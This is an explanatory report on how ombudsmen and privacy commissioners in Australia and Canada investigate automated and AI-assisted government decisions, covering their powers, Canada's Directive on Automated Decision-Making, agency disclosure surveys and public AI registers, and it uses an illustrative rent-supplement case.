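# How ombudsmen and privacy commissioners investigate AI-assisted government decisions

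## What ombudsmen and privacy commissioners can and cannot do

An ombudsman is an independent public office that investigates complaints about how government bodies treat people and usually recommends remedies. A privacy commissioner, called a data protection authority in Europe, is an independent office that oversees how organisations collect, use and disclose personal information. Both now handle complaints about administrative decisions that software made or influenced. An administrative decision is a decision by a public body that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as the refusal of a visa or a welfare payment. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or assists the official who makes it. In this report, an AI-assisted decision is any administrative decision that such a system made or influenced, even if the software only follows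 fixed rules.

### One complaint, from receipt to report

Suppose that a man applies to an Australian federal department for a rent supplement. The department's software gives his application 46 points, below the cut-off of 50, and a case officer signs the refusal. The department tells him only that he did not reach the eligibility threshold. He complains to the department, gets the same sentence back, and writes to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the office that takes complaints about federal agencies. The man and the supplement are fictional, but the procedure comes from the Ombudsman Act 1976, in the version that the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) published in February 2025.

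The Ombudsman's staff first decide whether to take the complaint. The office must investigate complaints about "a matter of administration", but section 6 sets out several exceptions. The office can decline if the man knew of the refusal more than twelve months before he complained, or if he has not yet raised the matter with the department. It can also decline if a tribunal could review the refusal and it would be reasonable for him to seek that review. If he has already gone to a tribunal, the Ombudsman must not investigate unless there are special reasons to do so. These last two rules matter a good deal in benefit cases, where a right to tribunal review is common.

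To decide whether to investigate, staff can make preliminary inquiries of the head of the department. In this case, they ask whether software played any part in the decision. The department replies that an officer made it "with support from a scoring tool", which is enough to keep the file open. The Ombudsman then tells the head of the department that an investigation is starting, and conducts it in private.

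The Ombudsman can then use section 9 to demand records or answers, by written notice, from anyone who seems able to supply them, including the company that built the software. The recipient cannot refuse on the ground that another statute makes the material secret, that an answer might be incriminating, or that the material is legal advice to the department. Only the Attorney-General can block the demand, by certifying that disclosure would, for instance, prejudice defence or reveal Cabinet deliberations. If the recipient ignores the notice, the Ombudsman can ask the Federal Court to order compliance. Investigators can also enter the department's offices or, after written notice, read its electronic records remotely.

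In this case the investigator asks for the scoring rules that applied on the day and for whatever the case officer saw on screen. The software had treated a one-off back payment as monthly income, which took nine points off the man's score, but the officer had seen only the total.

The Ombudsman cannot report this yet, because section 8 forbids a critical report until the head of the department and the officer principally concerned have had a chance to respond, in person or in writing. In practice, this means the department sees the draft finding first. The department agrees to correct the man's file but not to search for other people with the same error, because it thinks the income rule follows its policy manual.

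The Ombudsman sends the final report, with reasons and recommendations, to the department and a copy to the minister. The Ombudsman can ask the department what it proposes to do and set a deadline for the answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Ombudsman can write to the Prime Minister, and after that can send a special report to both houses of Parliament with the department's comments attached. A less confrontational way to publish is to give the minister a report on any matter arising from the office's work, which the minister must table within 15 sitting days. The Ombudsman could not have granted the supplement at any stage, and the refusal stands until the department or a tribunal changes it.

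A complaint to Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner follows a similar process, with a few differences that matter to the complainant. Investigators review records, interview people, and turn to mediation if they find a violation, according to the FIPA guide to the process. Under the *Privacy Act* (Government of Canada, 1985), both sides can make representations, but neither has a right to see or comment on the other's. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation (Malone, 2026, *A Skewed "Modernization"*), while Canada's private-sector privacy law gives the same Commissioner one year. Publication is also harder because strict confidentiality duties let the Commissioner's office publish findings under the Act only in limited circumstances, such as annual or special reports to Parliament (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Investigations into federal institutions*).

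### The standard each office applies

Lord Richard Balfe, reporting to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, noted that ombudsmen follow no standardised model but share the task of protecting people against maladministration and breaches of human rights. The Council of Europe observes that because the service is free, people who cannot afford a court case can use it. Ombudsmen do not act as the complainant's lawyer. In Australia, according to AustLII's *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making*, the Ombudsman advocates for neither complainants nor agencies.

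Maladministration means conduct by a public body that is unlawful, unreasonable, unjust or otherwise below the standard of good administration. Section 15 of Australia's Ombudsman Act does not use the word, but its list of grounds gives it content. The Ombudsman can report on an action that:

- appears to have been contrary to law;
- was unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory;
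- followed a law or practice that is itself, or may be, unreasonable or unjust;
- rested wholly or partly on a mistake of law or fact;
- was "otherwise, in all the circumstances, wrong".

Further grounds apply where an official had discretion, meaning the law left the choice open. The official may have used it for an improper purpose, weighed irrelevant considerations or ignored relevant ones. Another ground is that the official should have given reasons, meaning the facts, rules and judgements behind the particular decision, but did not.

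The father's case fits several of these grounds. Counting a back payment as monthly income looks like a mistake of fact. If the policy manual does require it, the Ombudsman can rely on the third ground and recommend changing the manual or even the statute. A court reviewing whether the refusal was legal would generally have to stop once it found that the department had followed a valid law.

The ground about reasons applies only to the exercise of a discretionary power, and a system that applies fixed conditions may leave no discretion to exercise. An investigator would then have to address the missing explanation on another ground, for example by finding the whole action unreasonable. The New South Wales Ombudsman Act is broader. Under its original text, conduct is wrong if "reasons should be given but are not given", with no mention of discretion (NSW Legislation, 1974).

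A privacy commissioner has the narrower job of investigating whether a public body complied with privacy law. In Canada, sections 4 to 8 of the Privacy Act set out the main duties. A federal institution must normally collect personal information directly from the person and tell them why. When it uses information to make decisions about people, it must take "all reasonable steps" to keep that information accurate, up to date and complete, and it must keep it long enough for them to have a reasonable chance of getting access to it. It cannot use the information for a purpose unconnected with the original one unless the person consents or the Act permits it, and similar limits apply to disclosure.

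If the rent supplement were Canadian, the Commissioner could ask whether the income figure was accurate and whether the department had obtained it for a compatible purpose. The Commissioner would have no obvious basis for asking whether 50 was a fair cut-off, because a badly chosen threshold can be applied to accurate data. Where both kinds of office exist, a complaint may belong to either. The Australian Act therefore requires the Ombudsman to consult the Information Commissioner, who oversees federal privacy law there, when a complaint would be better handled by that office, so that the two do not run the same inquiry.

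Ombudsmen and privacy commissioners also have to divide their attention between AI-assisted decisions and more ordinary business. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada counted 3,146 complaints under the Privacy Act in 2025–26, up 62 percent, according to its annual report to Parliament, *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026). For the institutions that drew the most complaints, the usual complaint was that a request for one's own file had been refused or answered late.

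### Powers and limits

Both offices can also open an own-motion investigation, which needs no complaint. This matters for automated systems because a person with a wrong score may never learn they were scored. The main powers under the two Acts compare as follows.

| | Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia | Privacy Commissioner, Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Compel evidence | Yes, including answers on oath; the Federal Court can enforce a notice (ss 9, 11A, 13) | Yes, with the powers of a superior court, except for Cabinet confidences (s 34) |
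| Investigate on own motion | Any matter of administration within the remit (s 5) | Compliance with the duties in ss 4 to 8 (s 37) |
| Recommend a remedy | Yes, including a change in the law (s 15) | Yes (ss 35, 37) |
| Report to Parliament | Yes (ss 17, 19) | Yes, yearly or by special report (ss 38, 39) |
| Annul or replace the decision | No | No |
| Fine the agency | No | No |

The Ombudsman cannot investigate a minister's own actions, judges or the intelligence agencies. It can investigate a department's advice to its minister and the actions of an official to whom the minister has delegated a power. Most complaints about tax administration go to a separate office.

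Two of the Ombudsman's powers have some legal effect, though neither decides the claim. If an agency has taken unreasonably long to decide an application and the law sets no time limit, the Ombudsman can issue a certificate that the agency is deemed to have refused it, which lets the applicant go to a tribunal. The Ombudsman can also ask the Administrative Review Tribunal for an advisory opinion on how an agency used a power.

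Canadian courts offer little help to someone who complains that a government institution misused their personal information or held inaccurate information about them. Under the Privacy Act (current to 17 June 2026), a complainant can seek Federal Court review only after an institution has refused them access to their own information. The Commissioner can take that kind of case to court with the person's consent, and can also challenge certain exempt collections of records. If the Commissioner finds that a department used inaccurate data to refuse a benefit, and the department does nothing about it, the Act provides no similar way to go to court. The government began a review of the Act in April 2026.

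### Offices with stronger powers, and other bodies that review decisions

European data protection authorities are the main exception. Article 58 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows them to order an organisation, including a public body, to change or stop its processing of personal data. They can also impose fines, although Article 83 lets each member state decide whether public bodies can be fined.

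Quebec's access to information commission, the province's privacy regulator, can issue orders too. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a representative of the commission said it had issued an order after a joint investigation with three other Canadian privacy offices, and that the order was under appeal in the courts at the time. Quebec law also allows fines against public bodies. Antoine Guilmain, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, puts penal fines under section 158 of the province's access statute at $3,000 to $30,000, and the firm Lavery puts the maximum under section 159 at $150,000. Both say the amounts double for repeat offences. These sums are small for a government department, but it cannot simply refuse a fine as it can a recommendation.

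Binding powers lead to litigation. Canada's federal Information Commissioner, who handles complaints about access to general government records, can issue orders that the Privacy Commissioner cannot. Malone counted 29 Federal Court cases begun in 2025 that named the Information Commissioner's office as a party, compared with four for the Privacy Commissioner. He links the growth in her court caseload to institutions challenging her orders and to her own applications to enforce them. The two offices do different work, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much litigation order-making causes, but an agency has much less reason to go to court over a recommendation.

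Several other bodies might also look at the father's refusal:

- A court could rule that the refusal was unlawful and set it aside. It would usually send the claim back to the department, which might refuse it again on better grounds.
- A tribunal with power to review the merits could look at the claim afresh and grant the supplement.
- An auditor would be more likely to examine the scoring programme as a whole, asking whether it was well run and worth the money, and would have no remedy for one applicant.
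- A regulator with penalty powers could punish a breach of the rules it enforces, but the fine would not go to him.

An ombudsman can take up one person's complaint and use it to investigate the design of the whole system, which a tribunal rarely does. The ombudsman then has to persuade the agency to act on its findings.

### Rules, predictions and generated text

The evidence an investigator needs depends on the kind of software. A fixed-rule system applies business rules, the conditions and calculations that someone has programmed into it, such as subtracting nine points if monthly income exceeds a certain sum. Given the same data and the same version of the rules, it always produces the same answer, and a person can redo the calculation by hand. Developers train a predictive model on thousands of old files, and it uses patterns in those cases to give a new applicant a score, such as the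 estimated chance of an overpayment. Nobody wrote a rule that this applicant should score 46, so an investigator has to look at the training data, the inputs and the error rates for different groups. Generative AI produces new text, such as a summary of a case file or a draft refusal letter. It can leave out or invent a fact, and its wording may change if it is run again on the same file, so the investigator needs the text that the official actually read. The father's score could have come from a points table or a predictive model, and he cannot tell which from the letter. Many of the systems that ombudsmen have investigated use fixed rules and involve no machine learning.

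### Answering for a decision and paying for it

Both Acts separate the duty to give an account from punishment. When an Australian official answers a section 9 notice, the answer is generally not admissible against that official in other proceedings, and the official is not liable under other laws for disclosing it. Canada's Privacy Act has a similar rule for evidence. The penalties are mostly for obstruction. The Ombudsman Act makes it an offence for the person in charge of a department's premises to deny investigators reasonable facilities and assistance, but not for an official to assess someone's income wrongly.

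An ombudsman's power to demand documents is worth much less if the people who hold them choose what to mention. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme built on fixed rules, raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income. *Action to stop Robodebt happening again*, a press release from Dreyfus, the then Attorney-General, says a royal commission found that some officials and agencies had acted to mislead the Ombudsman and impede the investigation. Parliament responded by strengthening officials' duty to account to the Ombudsman. *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, from the Australian Public Service Commission, explains that since 15 February 2025 agency heads and staff must use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and staff should hand over relevant material even if the request did not name it. Failure to assist may breach the public service's code of conduct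 and lead to sanctions. The opposition politician Paul Fletcher (2024) told Parliament that, as he understood it, agency heads already generally gave this help, but the royal commission's finding suggests that this was not always the case.

Two Canadian cases, neither about an automated decision, show how differently agencies can respond to a privacy commissioner's findings. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the prison service had recorded staff using force on an inmate and then failed to keep the video, against its own policy. The missing record was itself the serious failure, and the service agreed to random audits. The office also found that when people asked the immigration department for their full files, it routinely retrieved only a short version. The department gave the complainant the full file but declined to change its procedure for anyone else.

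The prison service could not produce its record, so it had little with which to defend itself. The immigration department knew what its procedure was and kept it despite losing the argument. Two cases prove nothing, but they suggest that where an office can demand an explanation but cannot punish, an agency's main risk is being unable to explain what it did. This hypothesis is worth testing against investigations of automated systems. It would be weakened if agencies that could not reconstruct their decisions regularly escaped criticism, or if agencies that explained theirs fully and clearly fared just as badly.

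## Which decisions count as AI-assisted, and how an office finds out

An ombudsman or privacy commissioner can question the software behind a decision only if they know software was used. They can ask the agency, as the investigator did in the rent supplement case, but the answer depends on what the agency thinks the question covers. The NSW Ombudsman (2024), in *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*, warned that agencies sometimes wrongly assume a system does not count if a person takes part somewhere in the process. An agency that assumes this can honestly tell an investigator that it used no such system.

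### Full and partial automation

Canada's federal government has put its own answer in writing. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making tells departments which safeguards they need, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains which systems it covers. Full automation means that the system makes the decision about a client on its own. Partial automation means that the system contributes to the decision, which it can do by:

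- giving information to an officer;
- producing an assessment or other analysis that influences the officer's decision;
- making one or more of the smaller decisions that lead to the final one.

The directive applies to both kinds, whoever signs the letter. A score, recommendation or summary is enough if the officer sees it while deciding. If the rent supplement were Canadian, the refusal would be a partially automated decision, because software produced the 46 points and an officer acted on them. The directive also applies if the system makes the final decision and an officer only reviews it, regardless of how much the officer contributes.

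Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) used a similarly broad definition in their survey of New South Wales government bodies, *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*. They included tools that only guide an official through a process or automate part of the fact-finding. They reasoned that software can close off options, or shape how an official understands a case, long before anyone decides it.

### Testing the boundary

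To be in scope, a Canadian system has to meet two main conditions. It must play a part in an administrative decision, such as assessing a benefit claim, admitting someone to Canada, appointing a public servant or opening an investigation into a person's conduct. It must also replace or assist human judgement. The technique does not matter, and the guide lists plain rules and robotic process automation alongside neural networks and generative AI. A fixed-rule system is in scope if people used their experience and discretion to devise its rules, but not if it only performs a calculation or applies straightforward criteria found in a law or regulation.

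The guide's own examples show how close together the two sides can be.

| Task | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Client information that officers use to judge eligibility | An unclassified news article for a team |
| Sorting applications | By complexity, using criteria that the machine defined | By age or province, under legislated rules |
| Checking applicants | A score or classification of the client | A minimum age of 18 fixed by regulation |
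| Chatbots | One that officers use to recommend a course of action | One that directs clients to government websites |
| Working out figures | The probability that a transaction is fraudulent | A cost based on published prices |

The same generative model could write both of the summaries in the first row, so an investigator who learns that a department has bought a summarising tool still has to ask who reads the summaries and what they decide afterwards. With sorting, two applicants might wait equally long, but the directive would protect only the one the software sorted by its own criteria, not the one it sorted by a legislated rule about age or province. The justification is that applying such a rule takes no judgement, so the software has none to replace.

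That works well for a date of birth but less well for a word like "income". In the rent supplement case, the department thought its manual had settled whether the back payment counted. A department that considers the law clear has a reason to treat its system as a calculator and leave it out. In Australia, the Robodebt royal commission found that the scheme's income averaging did not comply with the income calculation provisions of social security law, as the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) recalls in its January 2026 report on automated decisions. Read correctly, the Canadian guide would cover such a system, because the averaging rule did not come from the statute. But officials who believed it did could have classified the system as a legislated calculation. The exemption is least reliable where the meaning of the law is in dispute, so an investigator should check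 the legal basis before accepting it.

Whether chatbots count is also debatable. Weatherall and colleagues included public-facing ones because a chatbot or guided web form can misinform people and cause them to miss out on entitlements. Their wider scope reflects the remit of the NSW Ombudsman, which is not limited to formal decisions. If a Canadian government chatbot sent someone to the wrong page, that person would have none of the directive's safeguards.

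### What the directive leaves out

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, because the agency's own statute takes it outside the policy, and Invest in Canada Hub is excluded for a similar reason. The Canadian Armed Forces do not meet the definition of a department, although the Department of National Defence does. The version before the June 2025 amendments also excluded agents of Parliament, including the Privacy Commissioner's office, but allowed excluded bodies to adopt the requirements by agreement.

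The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones only if the department has significantly modified them. Significant modifications include upgrading what a system can analyse, applying it to a new group of people or using it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to cloud hosting do not count, and retraining a model does not count if it has no significant effect on how the system analyses cases. The retraining exception deserves some suspicion, because a retrained model can give the same applicant a different score and the department judges whether the change is significant.

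The directive does not cover national security systems either, though the guide encourages departments to follow every requirement that would not harm security, for example by complying with everything except specific transparency rules. Experiments in a test environment are also exempt, but the directive applies to a pilot as soon as its output contributes to decisions about real clients, even if only a few.

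None of these gaps limits what the Privacy Commissioner can investigate, because that power comes from the Privacy Act and not from the directive. But an investigator may find nothing public about an unmodified system from 2015, whereas a system in scope should have a published impact assessment to start from.

### What agencies report when someone asks

An office that waits for complaints will miss most systems, so the NSW Ombudsman commissioned a university team, Weatherall and colleagues, to send a questionnaire to every state agency and local council in 2023. When the project began, no law expressly required these bodies to report their use of automated decision systems. The questionnaire asked each body to name, classify and briefly describe every system it was using, had recently used or planned to use within three years.

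| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 206 | 128 |
| Responded | 77 (37%) | 35 (27%) |
| Reported at least one system | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported in the survey | 136 | 77 |
| Systems in the Ombudsman's final list | 198 | 77 |

The survey found 213 systems, and the Ombudsman's follow-up brought the final list to 275. During the survey, the office avoided pressuring agencies because university ethics rules required participation to be voluntary. Afterwards, staff saw that several major departments had not answered and that outsiders would not understand some of the descriptions. The Ombudsman then sent every department the list for its portfolio, said the office intended to publish it, and invited corrections. Every department replied, including those that had not answered the survey.

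The 37% and the 100% are not directly comparable, because the letters went only to departments, whose response rate was already higher, while the survey also went to 195 smaller agencies. Still, an oversight office uncovered dozens of systems by sending letters, without using any power to compel an answer. Councils received no such letter, and their figure is based on the 35 that responded.

Most of the gaps seem to have had ordinary causes. Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems, and for many the survey was the first attempt to list them. It also coincided with a state election and a change of government. But some officials suggested that publishing even a system's name could create a cyber security risk, and a few said informally that they feared scrutiny or calls to shut a system down. No agency gave that as its reason for not taking part. The Ombudsman concluded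 that voluntary reporting would not produce a comprehensive register.

The total of 275 also depends on what each agency counted as a system. The state's births, deaths and marriages registry, for example, runs an online birth registration service built on a large database called LifeLink, and its staff disagreed about which of the two to report. Small bodies tended to list small tools, while the transport agencies listed large systems with many automated functions. Weatherall and colleagues therefore call their work a mapping rather than a count.

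The most common type of software among state bodies in the survey was the structured decision-making tool, which takes an official through set questions or steps. It appeared in 45 of the 136 systems. Fully automated rule-based systems accounted for 24, and tools that assess risk, predict, profile or classify for 18. Respondents could tick more than one type, and they left about a quarter of the systems unclassified. Among councils, fully automated rule-based systems were the most common. These figures are from 2023, and the planned systems leaned towards chatbots and other language tools, so the mix has probably changed. Still, they suggest that an investigator in New South Wales who looked only for machine learning would have missed many of the systems in use.

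### What a member of the public can find

Weatherall and colleagues also searched the same bodies' websites for words such as "algorithm", "automate" and "machine learning". They found 977 possible instances and judged 530 of them highly relevant, but could match only 12% to 18% of the systems in the survey to anything they had found online. This is partly because agencies often write about "digital" services or "online registration" without mentioning automation. The search also found things the survey had missed, such as a 2017 invitation to tender for equipment that reads number plates from moving vehicles. The agency may have cancelled the purchase, retired the equipment or not thought the survey covered it.

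The OAIC ran a similar test on the Australian federal government. This office oversees freedom of information as well as privacy. In October 2025 its staff identified 23 agencies that various statutes authorise to use automated decision-making, and checked whether a member of the public could find out from their websites if they actually did. The staff read each agency's AI transparency statement and publication plan and ran keyword searches. They did not ask the agencies anything. The results, in OAIC's report, were:

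- four agencies disclosed that they used automation in decisions;
- nine referred to it without confirming that they used it;
- ten did not mention it;
- none of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on it.

The four were the Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia (which pays welfare benefits), and the departments responsible for veterans and for health. Each did at least one thing well. For example, Services Australia had a web page on automation, and the veterans' department listed the relevant services and statutes. None explained in practical terms how it used automation to reach decisions.

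An agency that is allowed to automate decisions may not be doing so, so a lack of disclosure does not prove that it is hiding anything. OAIC staff therefore looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reviews. OAIC's summary lists two agencies as likely users that had not disclosed it, and 17 whose use the staff could not determine. The agency-by-agency results in the full report differ slightly. They show outside evidence of use by three agencies that had not disclosed any, although two of the three had mentioned automation somewhere. On either count, a member of the public could not tell whether most of these agencies automated anything.

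In one case, a regulator says in its transparency statement that it does not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. OAIC staff learned from the explanatory statement to a piece of legislation that the regulator's online portal calculates fees automatically. A fee calculator doesn't need AI, so the transparency statement may be accurate and still leave readers believing that people do all the work. The OAIC recommends that agencies disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning. In Canada, the directive probably wouldn't cover the same calculator, because it calculates a cost based on published prices.

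The OAIC argues that Australian agencies already have to publish their use of automation, because the Freedom of Information Act obliges them to publish "operational information", meaning the rules, policies and practices they use in making decisions that affect the public. Under section 10 of the Act, an agency must not disadvantage people by applying an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known about it. However, the OAIC's own guidelines had never mentioned automation. The office has promised to add it and planned to begin consulting on the change in 2026. Separately, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires privacy policies to state when software substantially and directly makes decisions that significantly affect people.

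### Public registers

A register saves people from searching hundreds of websites. But the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require public disclosure of government algorithmic systems, the lowest result of any indicator.

Canada published its first federal AI Register in November 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), it covers more than 400 systems across 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use. The Secretariat built the register from existing government data, which departments then validated. The register excludes AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers.

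*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries in the register. Each entry gives the system's name, description, main users, status, date, capabilities, data sources and results. It also says who developed the system and whether it draws on personal information banks, the collections of personal records held by federal institutions. The register is far from complete. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and it is unlikely that all those missing from the register have nothing to report. About a quarter of the entries do not specify their data practices. Of the listed systems, 44% were still in development and 39% were in production.

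The register and the directive also cover different systems. The Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive, but the register lists its systems, including one that looks for fraudulent transactions in billions of historical records. A fixed-rule system that assesses benefit claims may have to comply with the directive but be missing from the register, which is limited to AI. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a department did not automate a decision. The better place to look for a fixed-rule system is the impact assessment, which the directive requires the department to publish.

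The Government of Canada promises in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* that the next version will also include information about how each model was trained, who is accountable for it, how the department measures success and what it does about bias. In June 2026, a draft was on schedule for publication by the end of the year, and the government had finished a public consultation on what the new version should contain.

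European registers suggest what better entries might look like. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa points to the United Kingdom's register, which has a standardised list of information for each algorithm. If every department answers the same questions, a blank answer is easy to spot. She also recommends a dashboard like the one in the Dutch register, with charts of where and how the government uses AI, in addition to downloadable data for researchers. The Dutch Open Government Act gives the public a binding right of access to government information, including information about algorithmic decision-making, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI*. That right is useful to someone who already suspects that a system exists, but it does not by itself oblige an agency to put every system in a register.

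### Reading one entry

Suppose a traveller complains to Canada's Privacy Commissioner that border officers keep stopping her for extra questioning, and she suspects they are confusing her with someone else. One entry in the register that might be relevant describes Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, a tool the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. According to the entry, as quoted by Das and colleagues, the tool works across several datasets so that they are "properly indexed, identified, scored, and ranked". It draws on 28 personal information banks, more than any other system in the register.

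The investigator learns from this that the agency has a tool that scores and ranks, so the tool may have contributed to the officer's decision to stop her. Fuzzy search finds records that resemble a query without matching it exactly, which fits her suspicion of mistaken identity. Any of the 28 banks might hold a wrong or outdated record about her, and the investigator can ask to see what each one contains.

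She cannot tell from the entry whether the tool ever flagged her. None of the fields that Das and colleagues describe covers how similar two names must be to count as a match, how often the matches are wrong, what the officer sees on screen or whether the officer can dismiss a flag. They found that entries across the register seldom mention how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. The quoted description also leaves it unclear whether the fuzzy matching runs on fixed rules or a trained model.

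The entry also doesn't make clear whether the directive applies. The guide lists fuzzy matching as an example of a system the directive covers when it presents information to an officer. But the border agency could reply that the tool dates from before April 2020 and has not changed significantly, or that it is a national security system. So the investigator needs to ask when the agency acquired the tool, how the tool has changed since then, and whether the agency has completed an impact assessment.

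Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as decisions that people might contest. They are interpreting how departments describe their systems and did not examine the systems at work, but their interpretation fits some entries well. One entry describes a machine-learning tool at Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for employment insurance, that identifies cases in which recalculating a claim would change nothing. If staff skip those cases and the tool is wrong about one of them, the claimant loses money without receiving a decision to complain about. An own-motion investigation could find such errors by recalculating a sample of the skipped claims.

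## What Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires

If the border agency's name-matching tool does fall under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the investigator can ask for proof that the agency did each thing the directive requires before using the tool. But the government wrote these requirements for itself, checks its own compliance and can change the requirements without going to Parliament.

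### An instruction, not a statute

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for the federal government, and its Secretariat drafts and administers them. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies trace the directive's authority to the Financial Administration Act. They quote the government's definition of a directive as a "formal instruction that obliges departments to take (or avoid) specific action". The directive's duties fall on the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, or on another senior official whom the deputy head (the department's top official) has named.

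Officials have to follow the directive, but they owe that duty to the Treasury Board, not to the people whose cases they decide. The directive does not let a refused applicant sue because a department skipped a step. It is also much easier to change than a statute. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Briefing Note* (2023) says the 2023 amendments went "for decision" to a single official, the Secretary of the Treasury Board.

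The directive has gone through four reviews, three of which changed the text:

- On 1 April 2019 the directive took effect. Departments had a year to comply.
- In March 2021 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the first amended text, which clarified the duties and strengthened those on transparency and quality.
- In 2021–22 a second review led to guidelines on how to interpret the directive, but no new text.
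- On 25 April 2023 the amendments from the third review came into force.
- In June 2025 the Secretariat published the text that came out of the fourth review.

The directive calls for a review every two years, so the next one should come around 2027. It was still in use in 2026. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide sur les responsabilités ministérielles en matière d'IA* (January 2026) tells departments to read the directive before they adopt AI.

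Out-of-date copies of the directive are easy to find and to mistake for the current one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft released for consultation in November 2024, contains much of what changed in 2025, but the final text differs. The duty to consult lawyers was clause 6.3.10 in the draft but is clause 6.3.12 in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance from October 2025, so the part on quality assurance must have gained at least two clauses. An investigator quoting a clause in a finding should take it from the current directive.

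### Before launch

A department starts with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that sets the system's impact level from I (lowest) to IV. The October 2025 guidance tells departments to complete it at the beginning of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system they built. The responsible official approves the final version, and the department publishes it on the government's open data portal. The department must then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

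The department must also consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept. If this step works properly, it would catch a scheme like Robodebt, whose averaging rule had no basis in the statute. But the clause requires only a consultation, so a department can comply and still go ahead against the advice.

If a department buys software, its contract must give the government the right to access and test the system, including every released version, when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case. The government must also be able to have outsiders do the testing. The 2023 text already required departments to obtain and store every released version of a vendor's components, and the draft extended this to software that the government writes itself. Stored versions matter because the software that scored an applicant in March may have changed by October. An old points table is easy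 to rerun, but if a vendor hosts a large model on its own servers, the department may have no copy to rerun unless it negotiated for one.

The 2023 text required a process for testing the data and the model for unintended bias and other factors that might unfairly affect the results. The draft added accuracy and human rights to that clause. A separate clause already required the department to check that its data was accurate, relevant and up to date. The data must also be traceable, so that someone can later work out where a figure came from. From Level II upwards, the department completes a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for assessing how a measure affects different groups of people. Under the draft, this analysis must identify any gaps in the data as well as the likely effects.

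Systems at Level II and above also need peer review. Before launch, the department consults qualified experts and publishes either their full review or a plain-language summary. The experts can come from another government body, a university or a non-governmental organisation, or they can be contractors. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) has advice for both departments and reviewers. The draft dropped the 2023 text's option of publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. Because a department picks its own reviewer and may be paying for the work, an investigator should treat a favourable review as a useful document and not as an independent audit.

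Finally, someone has to approve the system. Under the draft, the main requirements tighten with the impact level as follows.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice also points to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of the system, published online | Also an individual explanation with any denial or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
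| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System can decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The 2023 text was looser at the lower levels, requiring no notice at Level I and no specific approval at Levels I and II. In the draft, training requirements also increase with the level. Staff learn how to use and explain the system at the lower levels, and need recurring training that covers its technical side at Levels III and IV.

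The requirements change most between Levels II and III. At Levels I and II, software can refuse someone a benefit without an official seeing the case, but from Level III an official must make the final decision. A department that wants full automation therefore has a strong reason to prefer a score that puts its system in Level II.

### When the system decides a case

Suppose the rent supplement from the Australian example were Canadian and its scoring tool were at Level II. Before the man applied, the department should have told him on its website, on the paper form and on the telephone line that an automated system would make or assist the decision. After refusing him, it should have explained the main factors in the result. The draft lists the scoring and the weight of particular factors as examples of what to explain, and adds that the explanation must cover how officers used the output.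 A letter saying that he "did not reach the eligibility threshold" would fall well short of this. A proper letter might have shown him that his monthly income had lowered his score by nine points, and he could have spotted the back payment himself.

The directive requires the individual explanation only when the decision denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. If a triage tool puts someone's application in a slow queue, that isn't a denial, so the person could wait months with only the general explanation on the department's website. At Level I, even a refusal requires only the general explanation.

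The department must also tell the refused applicant how to challenge the decision. The 2023 text required departments to provide "any applicable recourse options", which means whatever appeal or review already exists. Bitar and colleagues are therefore generous in describing this as a recourse mechanism that could reduce the need to go to court. The draft went further than the 2023 text by requiring departments to ensure that the options are timely, effective and easy to access. Neither version lets people opt out of automation and ask for a human decision instead, a gap that Bitar and colleagues pointed out.

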